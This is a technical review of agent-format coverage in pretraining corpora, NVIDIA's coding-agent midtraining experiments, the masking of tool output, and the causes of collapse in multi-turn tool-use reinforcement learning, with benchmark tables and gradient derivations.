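| Build and system logs | NVIDIA midtraining data | 6.5 billion |

The projects split text into tokens differently, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful. The first four rows make up about 6 per cent of the 913 billion unique tokens in the training data of the largest StarCoder2 model. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses 20 billion tokens of Stack Exchange and 4.28 trillion tokens of web text, more than 200 times as much. More discussion threads are available than these samples suggest. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, started from about 177 million issue and pull-request threads before licence filtering.

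All these counts cover whole documents. In an issue thread, the trace may be ten lines out of a hundred, and the dataset papers don't measure how much of the text is program output. The logs are the only row that consists almost entirely of it. Singhal and colleagues took them from LogHub, a public collection of system logs, and from records of automated builds on GitHub. They added the logs because pull requests show what a developer changed but not how the software responded. *daVinci-Dev* faced the same limitation. It rearranged pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens, with the relevant files before the edits, but getting real test results and error messages required running an agent, which yielded 3.1 billion tokens.

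### How far the formats are covered

Even when training data includes a format, its arrangement and length may differ from what an agent reads. Dialogue that leads to tool calls and their results is rare, as Singhal and colleagues pointed out, but dialogue alone is not especially rare. Although the Olmo researchers held chat data back for later stages, NVIDIA's pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Nano includes synthetic teacher-student conversations about code and example responses of the kind used in fine-tuning.

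The length of a training example depends on the context length used in training as well as on the document. Lozhkov and colleagues accepted pull requests of up to about 25,000 tokens but trained with a context of 4,000 tokens and later 16,000, so the longest ones never fitted into one context. Olmo 3's pretraining sequences are 8,192 tokens long.

The table below leaves out agent runs that developers generated for training. "Unknown" means that there appears to be no published measurement.

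| Format | Present at all? | Interleaved with dialogue and actions? | Present at tens of thousands of tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Yes, but heavily reduced in StarCoder2's training set | Unknown | Unknown |
| Terminal output | Yes, in notebooks and build logs | Partly: notebooks alternate code and output, usually without dialogue | Yes in NVIDIA's midtraining logs; unknown in pretraining |
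| HTML | Yes: 99 GB in StarCoder2's training set, and tables in Dolma 3's PDFs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Error traces | Yes, in issue threads and forum questions; amount unknown | With dialogue, in issue threads; amount unknown | Unknown |
| API responses | Unknown; Nemotron-CC-Code-v1 keeps API references | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column partly supports the view that pretraining covers the formats agents read. Most of them are present only in small amounts, but a small share of several trillion tokens can still contain many examples. Direct tests are needed to show whether that is enough for a model to read JSON or HTML well. The other two columns offer much less support, mainly because nobody has counted the formats that appear inside documents. Dataset papers report tokens by source or file type instead. Such a count would be fairly easy for open corpora, since Python traces, for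 example, normally begin with the same fixed line.

### Agent transcripts in newer crawls

Public agent transcripts could eventually fill these gaps. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 complete coding runs from a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Some developers also publish logs of their own sessions with their code, as the SWE-chat sessions show.

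No one appears to have published a measurement of how many such transcripts have entered Common Crawl or the corpora built from it. The best-documented corpora are too old to contain many. Dolma 3's crawls end in December 2024, and the data for Nemotron 3 Nano includes GitHub files up to April 2025 and web pages up to mid-2025. Part of the Hugging Face collection records attempts at tasks from March to May 2026.

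Machine-generated pages can get into public corpora. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from tarpits and a data-poisoning service in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb. But those pages were built to attract crawlers and look like prose, and agent transcripts are not. If a developer saved a transcript as a JSON file, the 512-line limit in The Stack v2 would probably exclude it. If it appeared on a web page, it would have to pass the rules on symbols and repetition. Training might also split it up. *SERA* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, notes that a run often takes 32,000 tokens or more, enough to fill four of Olmo 3's pretraining sequences.

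Developers who want transcripts in their training data have mostly produced their own. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, says suitable runs are scarce and come from a narrow range of tasks. The model's developers built more than a million task environments and ran an agent in each. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes 70 billion tokens of coding trajectories made for continued pretraining, nearly five times the size of the notebook data in The Stack v2. These trajectories include failed runs that other projects would have thrown away.

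## How NVIDIA added agent data between pretraining and post-training

Post-training usually includes many agent transcripts, so it isn't obvious that adding more earlier would help. In October 2026, Singhal and colleagues published NVIDIA's midtraining recipe for coding agents and the experiments behind it. They tested the recipe on two models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with 30 billion parameters and Nemotron 3.5 Super with 120 billion. Each model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

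### Why the usual stages leave a gap

Pretraining sequences are only 8,000 tokens long, so a whole repository or a long agent run has to be split across several of them. The command that fixes a bug may then be in a different sequence from the error message that explains the bug. The later context-extension stage uses long enough sequences, but it is too brief to include hundreds of billions of tokens.

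Agent trajectories usually go into SFT. But Singhal and colleagues cite evidence that a model has less to gain from RL after a very long SFT stage, and they saw the same in their own training. Midtraining allowed sequences of 256,000 tokens and a budget of up to 500 billion tokens, so they could add trajectories there and keep SFT short.

### What went into the blend

| Source | Share of blend | Tokens in the longest run |
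|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with linked issues and repository files | 40.8% | 205 billion |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% | 101 billion |
| Replayed pretraining data | 20.0% | 101 billion |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 50 billion |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | 25 billion |
| Edits and commit histories | 3.0% | 15 billion |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6 billion |

Only the trajectories use a chat template. In the pull-request data, the repository's file tree and code come first, and the model learns to reconstruct the submitted change. For the repository data, NVIDIA generally kept only repositories in which at least a fifth of the code files import another file, and placed related files next to each other. The model then has to use code from tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Most of the blend therefore resembles an agent's context in length and subject matter, but not in arrangement.

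The system logs are the only source made up mainly of program output that the model learns to predict. NVIDIA split them into windows, each with 120 lines of context and 16 lines to predict. At least 30 per cent of the logs come from supercomputers and at least 12 per cent from automated builds, so much of this source is unlike what a coding agent usually reads. NVIDIA did not test the logs separately, and their effect would be hard to detect because they make up 1.2 per cent of the blend.

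The trajectories include more than a million runs and 30 million tool calls, from over ten harnesses. NVIDIA reserved the best runs for SFT and used the rest at this stage, including runs by older models. In an early version of the collection, about a third of the runs had more than 20 model turns, but fewer than 2 per cent had more than 100, so the data still has few examples of the longest sessions that developers have with coding agents.

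Replaying old pretraining data is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, but it didn't fully work for Lightning. In a test with 100 billion tokens, the learning rate that NVIDIA preferred for agent performance lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 79.7 to 61.7 per cent. A rate one-fifth as high lowered it by less than a point, but in early runs that rate had led to smaller gains after SFT. NVIDIA used the lower rate for Super, whose general scores stayed within about a point of their starting values through the first 65 billion tokens.

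### What the trajectories add

To evaluate midtraining, Singhal and colleagues gave the original and midtrained models identical SFT and compared the results. The SFT data was about 430,000 agent trajectories, which the models trained on for 33 billion tokens (short SFT) or 100 billion (full SFT). The experiment therefore measures how much midtraining helps a model that later gets extensive agent training.

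In the main ablation, NVIDIA trained Lightning for 100 billion tokens on either the full blend or one without trajectories. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved per attempt after full SFT. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in other languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks.

| Training before SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
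|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Midtraining without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Midtraining on the full blend | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Training on repositories, pull requests and logs alone raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so this gain may not be real. The full blend added another 3.0 points. In a second experiment, which started from a version of Lightning with an extended context window, the total gain was similar, at 3.4 points after 100 billion tokens.

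This suggests that long software documents don't prepare a model for agent work nearly as well as agent runs do, even when both cover the same kinds of code. The trajectories came to about 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount used in the full SFT that followed, but they made a difference. Some of it may come from the decisions they demonstrate, such as which file to open and when to rerun a test. NVIDIA didn't try adding the same tokens to SFT or pretraining instead, so the timing of the data may matter less than the amount.

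More midtraining helped on some benchmarks more than others. After 500 billion tokens, Lightning's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 55.8 to 62.8 per cent, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.4 points higher than after 100 billion. Training on 280 billion tokens raised Super's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks written from scratch, from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent. Super also gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Singhal and colleagues don't regard the loss as a consistent effect, because it did not appear after short SFT.

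### The same tasks in other harnesses

The clearest sign that unfamiliar input affects agents comes from running one model in several harnesses. The tasks and the model's weights stay the same, while the instructions, tool definitions and output formats change. These are Lightning's scores on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT:

| Harness | No midtraining | Midtraining without trajectories | Full blend |
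|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |

Without midtraining, the share of tasks the model solved was 17.6 points lower in Codex than in OpenHands, the harness that NVIDIA used for its main SWE-bench tests. Midtraining on the full blend reduced this difference to 2.4 points. It improved the score in all six harnesses, by 11.6 points on average. The gain was 3.8 points in OpenHands and averaged 13.2 points in the other five.

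The contrast is sharper for Super. After 65 billion tokens of midtraining and short SFT, its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 0.6 points in OpenHands and by an average of 8.6 points in the other five harnesses. Testing only in OpenHands would have missed most of the improvement.

Exposure to each harness's exact format can't explain all of this. In the early version of the trajectory collection, Codex accounted for 19 per cent of runs and Claude Code for 1.3 per cent, yet Lightning gained 14.9 points in Claude Code. Pi and Hermes don't appear among the labelled harnesses, although 3 per cent of the runs had no known label. The model seems to have learned something general about working with unfamiliar tools. NVIDIA didn't train on trajectories from a single harness for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the variety of harnesses contributed.

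The results also don't show whether the difficulty was in reading tool output or in calling the tools. Both depend on the harness, and some of the failures may resemble GPT-5's repeated calls to an editing tool that SWE-agent didn't offer. NVIDIA's RL test provides some evidence about the format of the models' own output. Over 20 training steps, errors such as malformed reasoning tags occurred in 0.34 per cent of the original model's runs and 0.03 per cent of the midtrained model's.

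### Runs that fill the context

Midtraining also made the agent less likely to run out of context. On SWE-bench Pro, 4.1 per cent of Lightning's runs failed by filling the 256,000-token window, compared with 0.6 per cent after 500 billion tokens of midtraining. The difference is 78 runs out of 2,193, or 3.6 points, about the same as the 3.5-point rise in the benchmark score. It may not account for the rise, because runs that fill the window are probably on hard tasks that the model might have failed anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, such failures fell by only 0.9 points while the score rose by 3.8.

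A lack of exposure to long text probably didn't cause these failures. The original model had already gone through NVIDIA's context extension to a million tokens, and both models had SFT at a context length of 256,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues think midtraining made the agent more efficient, which fits a change in behaviour better than a change in its ability to read long inputs.

The long documents did improve the model's reading on other tests. In *LoCoDiff*, a 2025 benchmark, a model receives the full commit history of a file and must reproduce the file's final version. The original Lightning model reproduced none of the 198 files exactly, and the midtrained one reproduced 26.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from the edits and commit histories. In two shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, the model reproduced 29.8 per cent of the files when half the data was of this kind and 1.3 per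 cent when none was. An agent needs a similar skill to keep track of a file it has edited several times since reading it.

The long sequences also prepared the model for context extension. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long inputs, Lightning scored 76.6 at 256,000 tokens after the usual extension stage alone and 79.7 when midtraining came first.

### Should a model learn to predict tool output?

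All of these runs masked tool responses from the loss. To check that choice, Singhal and colleagues midtrained Lightning twice for 100 billion tokens, with the tool responses masked in one run and counted in the other. Both models then had the same SFT, from an earlier version of NVIDIA's recipe that produced lower scores overall:

| Tool responses in midtraining | Solved per attempt | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
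|---|---|---|
| Masked | 37.8% | 53.0% |
| Counted in the loss | 27.5% | 41.6% |

Training the model to predict tool output lowered the score by 10.3 points, so poor prediction of tool output was probably not the main reason agents struggled. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tool responses are long and noisy, and that learning to predict them may use up capacity the model needs for choosing its own actions.

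The effect is surprisingly large, given that trajectories made up only about a tenth of the blend and tool responses were only part of each trajectory. The comparison used only one run of each kind. It also lacked a third model that had the earlier SFT but no midtraining, so the results don't show whether counting the tool responses did damage or only cancelled a benefit.

Other developers do train on tool output. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built to predict what code does when it runs. Its midtraining data includes 3 million agent trajectories, and the model learns to predict both the agent's turns and the environment's responses. Meta masked a random half of the responses because they weren't very diverse, and removed runs with near-identical sequences of actions. The finished model solved 65.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, with a step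 to choose among several candidate solutions per task. *daVinci-Dev* masked nothing in midtraining but masked tool output in SFT, and its 72-billion-parameter model solved 58.5 per cent.

These scores don't contradict NVIDIA's result, because a model that does well without masking might have done better with it. *daVinci-Dev* doesn't report a masked run. The harm from not masking could also differ between projects. If capacity is the problem, the harm should be greater for Lightning, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, than for models with 32 or 72 billion. NVIDIA didn't repeat the test on Super, which would have helped check this. The models also went through different post-training, and Code World Model's included extensive RL, which may have repaired some of the harm.

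The predictability of the output may also matter. Code World Model was trained on agent runs and on more than 120 million Python functions with a record of their local variables after each line. The code and its inputs usually determine those values, so a model can learn to work them out. When an agent opens a file for the first time, little in its context determines what the file contains, so training can't remove much of the loss on that text. The result of rerunning a test after an edit is less predictable than the variable values but more predictable than the unseen file.

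A developer could therefore train on the predictable parts of tool output and mask the rest. The midtraining setup in *IQuest-Q1* would allow this, since it sets the mask for each token separately, regardless of which role produced the text.

### What bits per byte measured

NVIDIA's base model predicted agent trajectories better than code, at 0.171 bits per byte compared with 0.238. But the trajectory score covers only the model's own decisive turns, so it leaves out all tool output.

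The method comes from Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, a companion study at NVIDIA. They take a successful run by a strong agent, replay it, and run the task's tests after each step that changes the code. The decisive step is the earliest one at which the tests pass:

$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of steps that change code, $P_{\le T}$ is the combined change up to step $T$, and $V$ is 1 if that change passes the tests. In the invented session from the start, the decisive step is the edit that replaces `qty` with `quantity`. The base model reads everything before that edit and is scored on how well it predicts the edit. Both words are already in the context, so the edit is easy to predict and a low score is expected. The score does not measure how well the model would have predicted the directory listing or the error trace.

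Singhal and colleagues masked the formatting of tool calls because it would otherwise have dominated the score, so the base model evidently assigned that notation a low probability. Yu and colleagues report that base models rarely complete agent benchmarks because they can't reliably write well-formed tool calls. Pretraining therefore doesn't fully prepare models for the formats agents use, but the evidence concerns the calls a model writes more than the tool output it reads.

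In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring reading, Yu and colleagues gave ten base models the record of a real run up to the decisive step and let each model try to finish the task up to 16 times. They ranked the models by the share of runs in which at least one attempt passed the tests. This ranking matched the order of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical order. At least some of the base models must have been able to use a long agent context that they couldn't have produced themselves, or the experiment wouldn't have separated them so well. However, some may have seen agent data before their release, since the term "base model" no longer guarantees only ordinary pretraining.

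Bits per byte on the decisive step ranked the ten models nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.915 when the score covered every step. The measure could rank these models yet fail to guide Singhal and colleagues' choice of recipe because the ten models come from several developers and differ greatly in ability, whereas versions of one model with slightly different data may end up only a point or two apart. During midtraining, Lightning's score on decisive steps fell from 0.171 to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens and to 0.140 after 500 billion. The drop confirms that Lightning was learning to predict such actions, but it is little help in deciding how much of each source to include.

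*IQuest-Q1* relies more on bits per byte. Its developers track this measure on held-out agent trajectories throughout pretraining and midtraining. They describe it as a fine-grained training signal, though they use it for evaluation and don't add it to the loss. They also test the separate abilities that long agent tasks require, which reduces the risk of depending on one number.

The text used to predict a model's performance can matter as much as the measure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model from the technology company Yandex, ranked training runs by loss and by benchmark results. The two rankings agreed only 42 per cent of the time when the developers measured loss on held-out training documents, but 94 per cent of the time when they used selected code.

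### Other ways to add agent data early

*daVinci-Dev* describes a mismatch between finished code and an agent's steps, which seems to matter most when a model gets little agent training later. With 0.11 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data, midtraining on rearranged pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench Verified score from 38.0 to 46.4 per cent. With 0.7 billion tokens, the same midtraining raised the score only from 56.6 to 58.2 per cent. Adding real agent runs to the midtraining data brought the score to 58.5 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points from the same addition.

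Without SFT, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.1 per cent after midtraining on real agent runs alone, and adding Python pull requests raised this to 54.8 per cent. A model can learn from the runs how to work with an environment, but there are too few of them to teach it the variety of code changes in the pull requests.

Yandex reached a similar conclusion. Its developers first added difficult reasoning problems without any tool use. After the same introductory agent training, their model did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories during pretraining closed much of the gap and made later RL more stable. Covering more subject areas helped more than generating additional tasks in the same ones. The results suggest that general ability, such as skill at reasoning, does not by itself make up for missing agent data.

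Agent data can also have mixed effects outside programming. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a 20.3-billion-token midtraining set for general tool use from web pages, PDFs, code and synthetic trajectories. They tested parts of it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, keeping SFT the same. BFCL tests whether a model writes correct function calls, τ²-Bench puts it in conversations with a simulated customer, and MCP-Universe connects it to real tools.

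| Midtraining data | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Filtered documents | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Documents and tool-use trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Documents and exercises based on them | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Adding trajectories to the documents made the model better at writing calls but worse on the two interactive benchmarks. Only the full mixture improved all three results. A model can therefore become familiar with the format of tool use without getting better at using tools over many steps. Jiang and colleagues filtered log files out of their code data, so gains like these don't require training on raw logs.

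Tool output used in training may not have to come from real programs. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a language model to invent tools and write their responses, then trained small Qwen3 models on the resulting trajectories with the ordinary next-token loss. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the part of BFCL that uses real functions contributed by users rose from 43.2 to 53.8 per cent. The baseline was the untouched base model and there was no shared SFT stage, so some of the gain may come just from learning how to write a tool call.

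## How tool feedback disturbs a model's predictions during reinforcement learning

In RL, the model produces its own trajectories instead of learning from finished ones, as it does in midtraining and SFT. Tool output affects what the model writes next, and training then adjusts the model on that text. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimpleTIR* that this loop can make training collapse. In their account, tool output is unlike the text the model saw in pretraining, the model writes more erratically after reading it, and the problem grows with every turn. Their experiments clearly show that training can collapse, but they provide weaker evidence that unfamiliar tool output is the cause.

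### How a Python interpreter can lower a base model's score

The tasks are mathematics problems, and the only tool is a Python interpreter. The model reasons in text, writes a block of code, reads the printed output and continues, for up to five rounds of code early in training and ten later. Xue and colleagues started from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models and applied RL without any SFT. They used no chat template, because its markers might be unfamiliar to a base model, and put the words "Code Execution Result:" before each tool output.

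They first tested the untrained models with and without the interpreter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in MATH-500 and several sets of competition problems:

| Benchmark | 7B, text only | 7B, with Python | 32B, text only | 32B, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| Olympiad | 15.4 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 21.7 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
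| AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

With the interpreter, the smaller model lost about two-thirds of its MATH-500 score. The larger model lost about a seventh but did better with Python on the three hardest sets.

These scores don't isolate the effect of reading tool output, because a model using tools must also write complete code blocks and return to the problem afterwards. A base model may fail at either. Even without tools, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one on MATH-500, which suggests that the scores partly reflect whether a base model gives its answer in the expected form.

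An interpreter can also help a model of this size. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, report results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model that had already been post-trained. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 27.3 to 40.2 per cent when it could run code. They also found that code that failed to run could still lead to a correct solution, because the failure made the model revise its work. Python prints the same kind of text for both models, so the base model's losses must depend on what it had already learned.

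### How training collapses

Xue and colleagues compared two ways of training with the interpreter. In the single-turn version, the model wrote one response, which could include a code block, and training went smoothly. In the multi-turn version, the model continued writing after the interpreter's output was added to its context. Performance collapsed in this version, with repeated spikes in the size of the gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the model's weights.

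They also examined one multi-turn run token by token. The interpreter's output in the early turns contained tokens to which the model had given extremely low probabilities. The model's own text was probable in the first turn, had improbable stretches in the second and third, and became nonsense in the fourth.

All of this happened even though they had masked the tool output from the loss, as NVIDIA did in midtraining. Masked output stays in the context, so it still affects every token the model writes afterwards. Those later tokens are the model's own actions, which RL is meant to adjust, so they can't be masked in the same way. Even if the tool output makes them improbable, they enter the loss and become part of the context for the next turn.

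Bai and colleagues had suggested a similar cause a few months earlier. They wrote that shifts between the model's reasoning and the tool's feedback accumulate as the model uses tools more often. They also wrote that the harness adds noise to the run if it misjudges where a code block ends, and that a fixed limit on tool calls can make the model's responses too alike. They masked tool feedback too, but combined this with other measures, such as running code only when the model had written a complete block.

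### Why an improbable token can cause a large update

SimpleTIR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward for its final answer. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by a normalising factor. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, and training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

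The size of the update also depends on how probable each token was. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $P(j)$. Suppose it samples token $c$. The derivative of $\log P(c)$ is $1 - P(c)$ with respect to the logit of $c$, and $-P(j)$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. The length of this vector of derivatives is

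$$\sqrt{(1-P(c))^2 + \sum_{j \neq c} P(j)^2} = \sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

If the sampled token has a probability of 0.9 and the rest is spread thinly over many tokens, the sum of squares is about 0.81 and the expression is $\sqrt{1 - 1.8 + 0.81}$, or about 0.1. If the sampled token has a probability of 0.001 and another token has 0.99, the sum is about 0.98 and the expression is $\sqrt{1 - 0.002 + 0.98}$, or about 1.4. The improbable token therefore produces a gradient on the logits about 14 times as large.

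The second case is rare, because a model with those probabilities picks the unlikely token once in a thousand times. A model that has become erratic is more likely to have a flat distribution. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of 0.001, the expression is about 1.0, still ten times its value for the confident choice.

This term can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so it can keep gradients large but can't make them explode. The explosion has to come from another factor in the full expression:

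$$\|\nabla_{z_t} J\| = \frac{m_t}{\sum_k m_k} \cdot \rho_t \cdot g_t \cdot |\hat{A}| \cdot \sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

Here $m_t$ is the loss mask, $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, and $g_t$ is a switch that turns off updates beyond a set limit. The importance ratio, $\rho_t$, is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The two models differ because training splits each batch of attempts into smaller parts and updates the weights after each part.

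If a token's probability starts at 0.9, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed 1.11. A token that rises from 0.001 to 0.02 has a ratio of 20, although it is still unlikely. An update meant for other text can cause such a rise because all tokens share the same weights. GRPO limits increases in the ratio when an attempt has a positive advantage, but not when the advantage is negative, as it usually is for runs that end in nonsense.

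The calculation explains how improbable tokens can make training unstable. It applies regardless of why the tokens were improbable, so it can't show that unfamiliar tool output was the cause.

### Removing runs with void turns

To remedy this, Xue and colleagues leave a whole run out of the update if any of its turns is void. They define a void turn as a response that contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Such a response may contain half-finished code or repeated text, or the model may have stopped too early. The table compares this filter with alternatives for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the best scores the alternatives reached within 1,000 training steps.

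| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RL without a filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Masking the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Masking tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Ending a run at a void turn but still training on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leaving out runs with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

A baseline trained to reason in text alone scored 22.1 on AIME 2024, so unfiltered training with the interpreter was slightly worse than training without it. Adding the filter more than doubled the score of the model trained with the interpreter, to 50.5. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 59.9.

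Masking improbable tokens directly helped much less than it should have if they were the whole problem. Xue and colleagues say that the cut-off is hard to choose and that masking does not solve a second problem. If a run has three sound turns and then a nonsensical fourth, its single negative reward discourages the sound turns too, and the model learns to avoid using tools over several turns. The fourth row of the table supports this. Ending a run at the void turn prevents later nonsense, but training still penalised the turns before it, and the score reached only 26.1. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from no longer penalising sound early turns.

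The filter also does not use the tool output. It would discard a run in which the model stopped early for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar feedback, so its success is only indirect evidence about the effects of such feedback.

### Useful output is also hard to predict

Tool output, such as a git hash, can be improbable without being unfamiliar. Its low probability therefore doesn't confirm that it is out of distribution, although Xue and colleagues treat the interpreter's output this way. Running code is mainly useful when the model can't predict what it will print, so improbable output is to be expected. For example, answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that can't predict the answer at all should give each one a probability of about 0.001.

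Xue and colleagues' comparisons changed how training treated the runs, but not the wording of the tool output. A better test of whether unfamiliar formatting causes the collapse would give one group of runs a bare number and another group the same number in a sentence like those in textbooks. If formatting is the cause, the second group should train more smoothly.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, provide a partial test by comparing two kinds of feedback. They measured how uncertain a model is about its own next token, using the entropy of its probabilities:

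$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In a comparison of two agents, one used a search engine and the other a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, to a higher level than in the early part of the model's reasoning. The rise was larger after search results than after Python output.

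Search results cause the larger increase, but if rare formats were the cause, interpreter output would, because search results are mostly ordinary prose, which pretraining covers far better. Dong and colleagues attribute the increase to a distribution shift between the feedback and the model's own reasoning, and text can differ from that reasoning while being common in pretraining data. They explain the difference between the tools by the amount of information, since a search returns informative text and Python returns fixed numbers. A model that has just read several new facts has more ways to continue than one that has read a single number.

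The training method ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, has risen after a tool call, so the model tries several continuations of the same run. ARPO outperformed methods that sample only whole runs, with half as many tool calls in training.

### When uncertainty falls after a tool call

Feedback can also make a model more certain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B on the data that Dong and colleagues had used. A language model then judged each tool call as good or poor, and the researchers compared the average entropy of the model's reasoning before and after the call. The table gives the change in thousandths:

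| Model and type of call | Mathematics | Search | Deep search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, good calls | −37 | −14 | −23 | −25 |
| Qwen3-8B, poor calls | +18 | +38 | +3 | +19 |
| Llama3.1-8B, good calls | −41 | +1 | −30 | −24 |
| Llama3.1-8B, poor calls | −1 | +33 | +2 | +11 |

Good calls lowered entropy in five of six cases, and poor calls raised it in five of six. Format can't explain this difference for search, because a search engine returns its results in the same layout whether or not they are helpful. With Python, poor calls may return more error messages, so format could explain part of the difference.

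The two entropy studies are compatible. Dong and colleagues measured entropy over the first few dozen tokens after a call, while Li and colleagues averaged it over the whole passage up to the next call. Entropy could jump when the output arrives and then settle below its earlier level as the model interprets the output. Li and colleagues also found that rewarding calls that lowered entropy improved results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.4 per cent on five benchmarks with this reward and 38.9 per cent with ordinary GRPO.

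However, lower entropy doesn't mean the model is right. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on reasoning tasks, found that entropy often fell after tool feedback in runs with wrong answers as well as right ones. The study measured finished models and did no RL.

The pattern also depended on the harness. Gemma-4-31B-IT ran in several harnesses on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, and the runs were grouped by number of tool calls. In OpenClaw, average entropy was highest at one call and then declined. In OpenCode, the entropy of wrong runs rose with the number of calls and peaked at about four. If each new tool output pushed the model further from familiar text, entropy should have kept rising in both harnesses. The results give little support to the idea that this drift always accumulates, though the comparison is loose because runs with many calls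 may be on harder questions.

### When RL breaks the tool-call format

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues trace the collapse to the markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks from the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. The first model's average score fell from 3.5 per cent to zero, and the second's fell from 12.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

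The first model's outputs broke down in stages. Early in training, it kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Later, fragments of the tool-call markers appeared in its replies. By the end, it mostly wrote the marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the marker that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that RL had made these markers far too probable.

They checked whether the model had lost the underlying skill by testing it on another benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In Qwen's own tool-call format, which they had used in training, its average score fell from 31.6 per cent before RL to zero afterwards. In ACEBench's format, the average fell only from 26.0 to 24.8 per cent. The model could evidently still choose tools and fill in their arguments, but it could no longer write a call in the format it had trained on.

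This suggests that the model failed at writing rather than reading, but the evidence covers only short tasks. In ACEBench's format, the model scored zero on multi-turn tasks both before and after RL, so the test can't show whether the model could still use tool output over several turns.

The markers can't explain the collapse in SimpleTIR, because Xue and colleagues used no chat template. The two failures have something in common, since void turns often happened because the model ended its text too early. Unfamiliar feedback could also have started the process that Hao and colleagues describe. They tracked how often the markers appeared, which doesn't show how predictable the tool outputs were.

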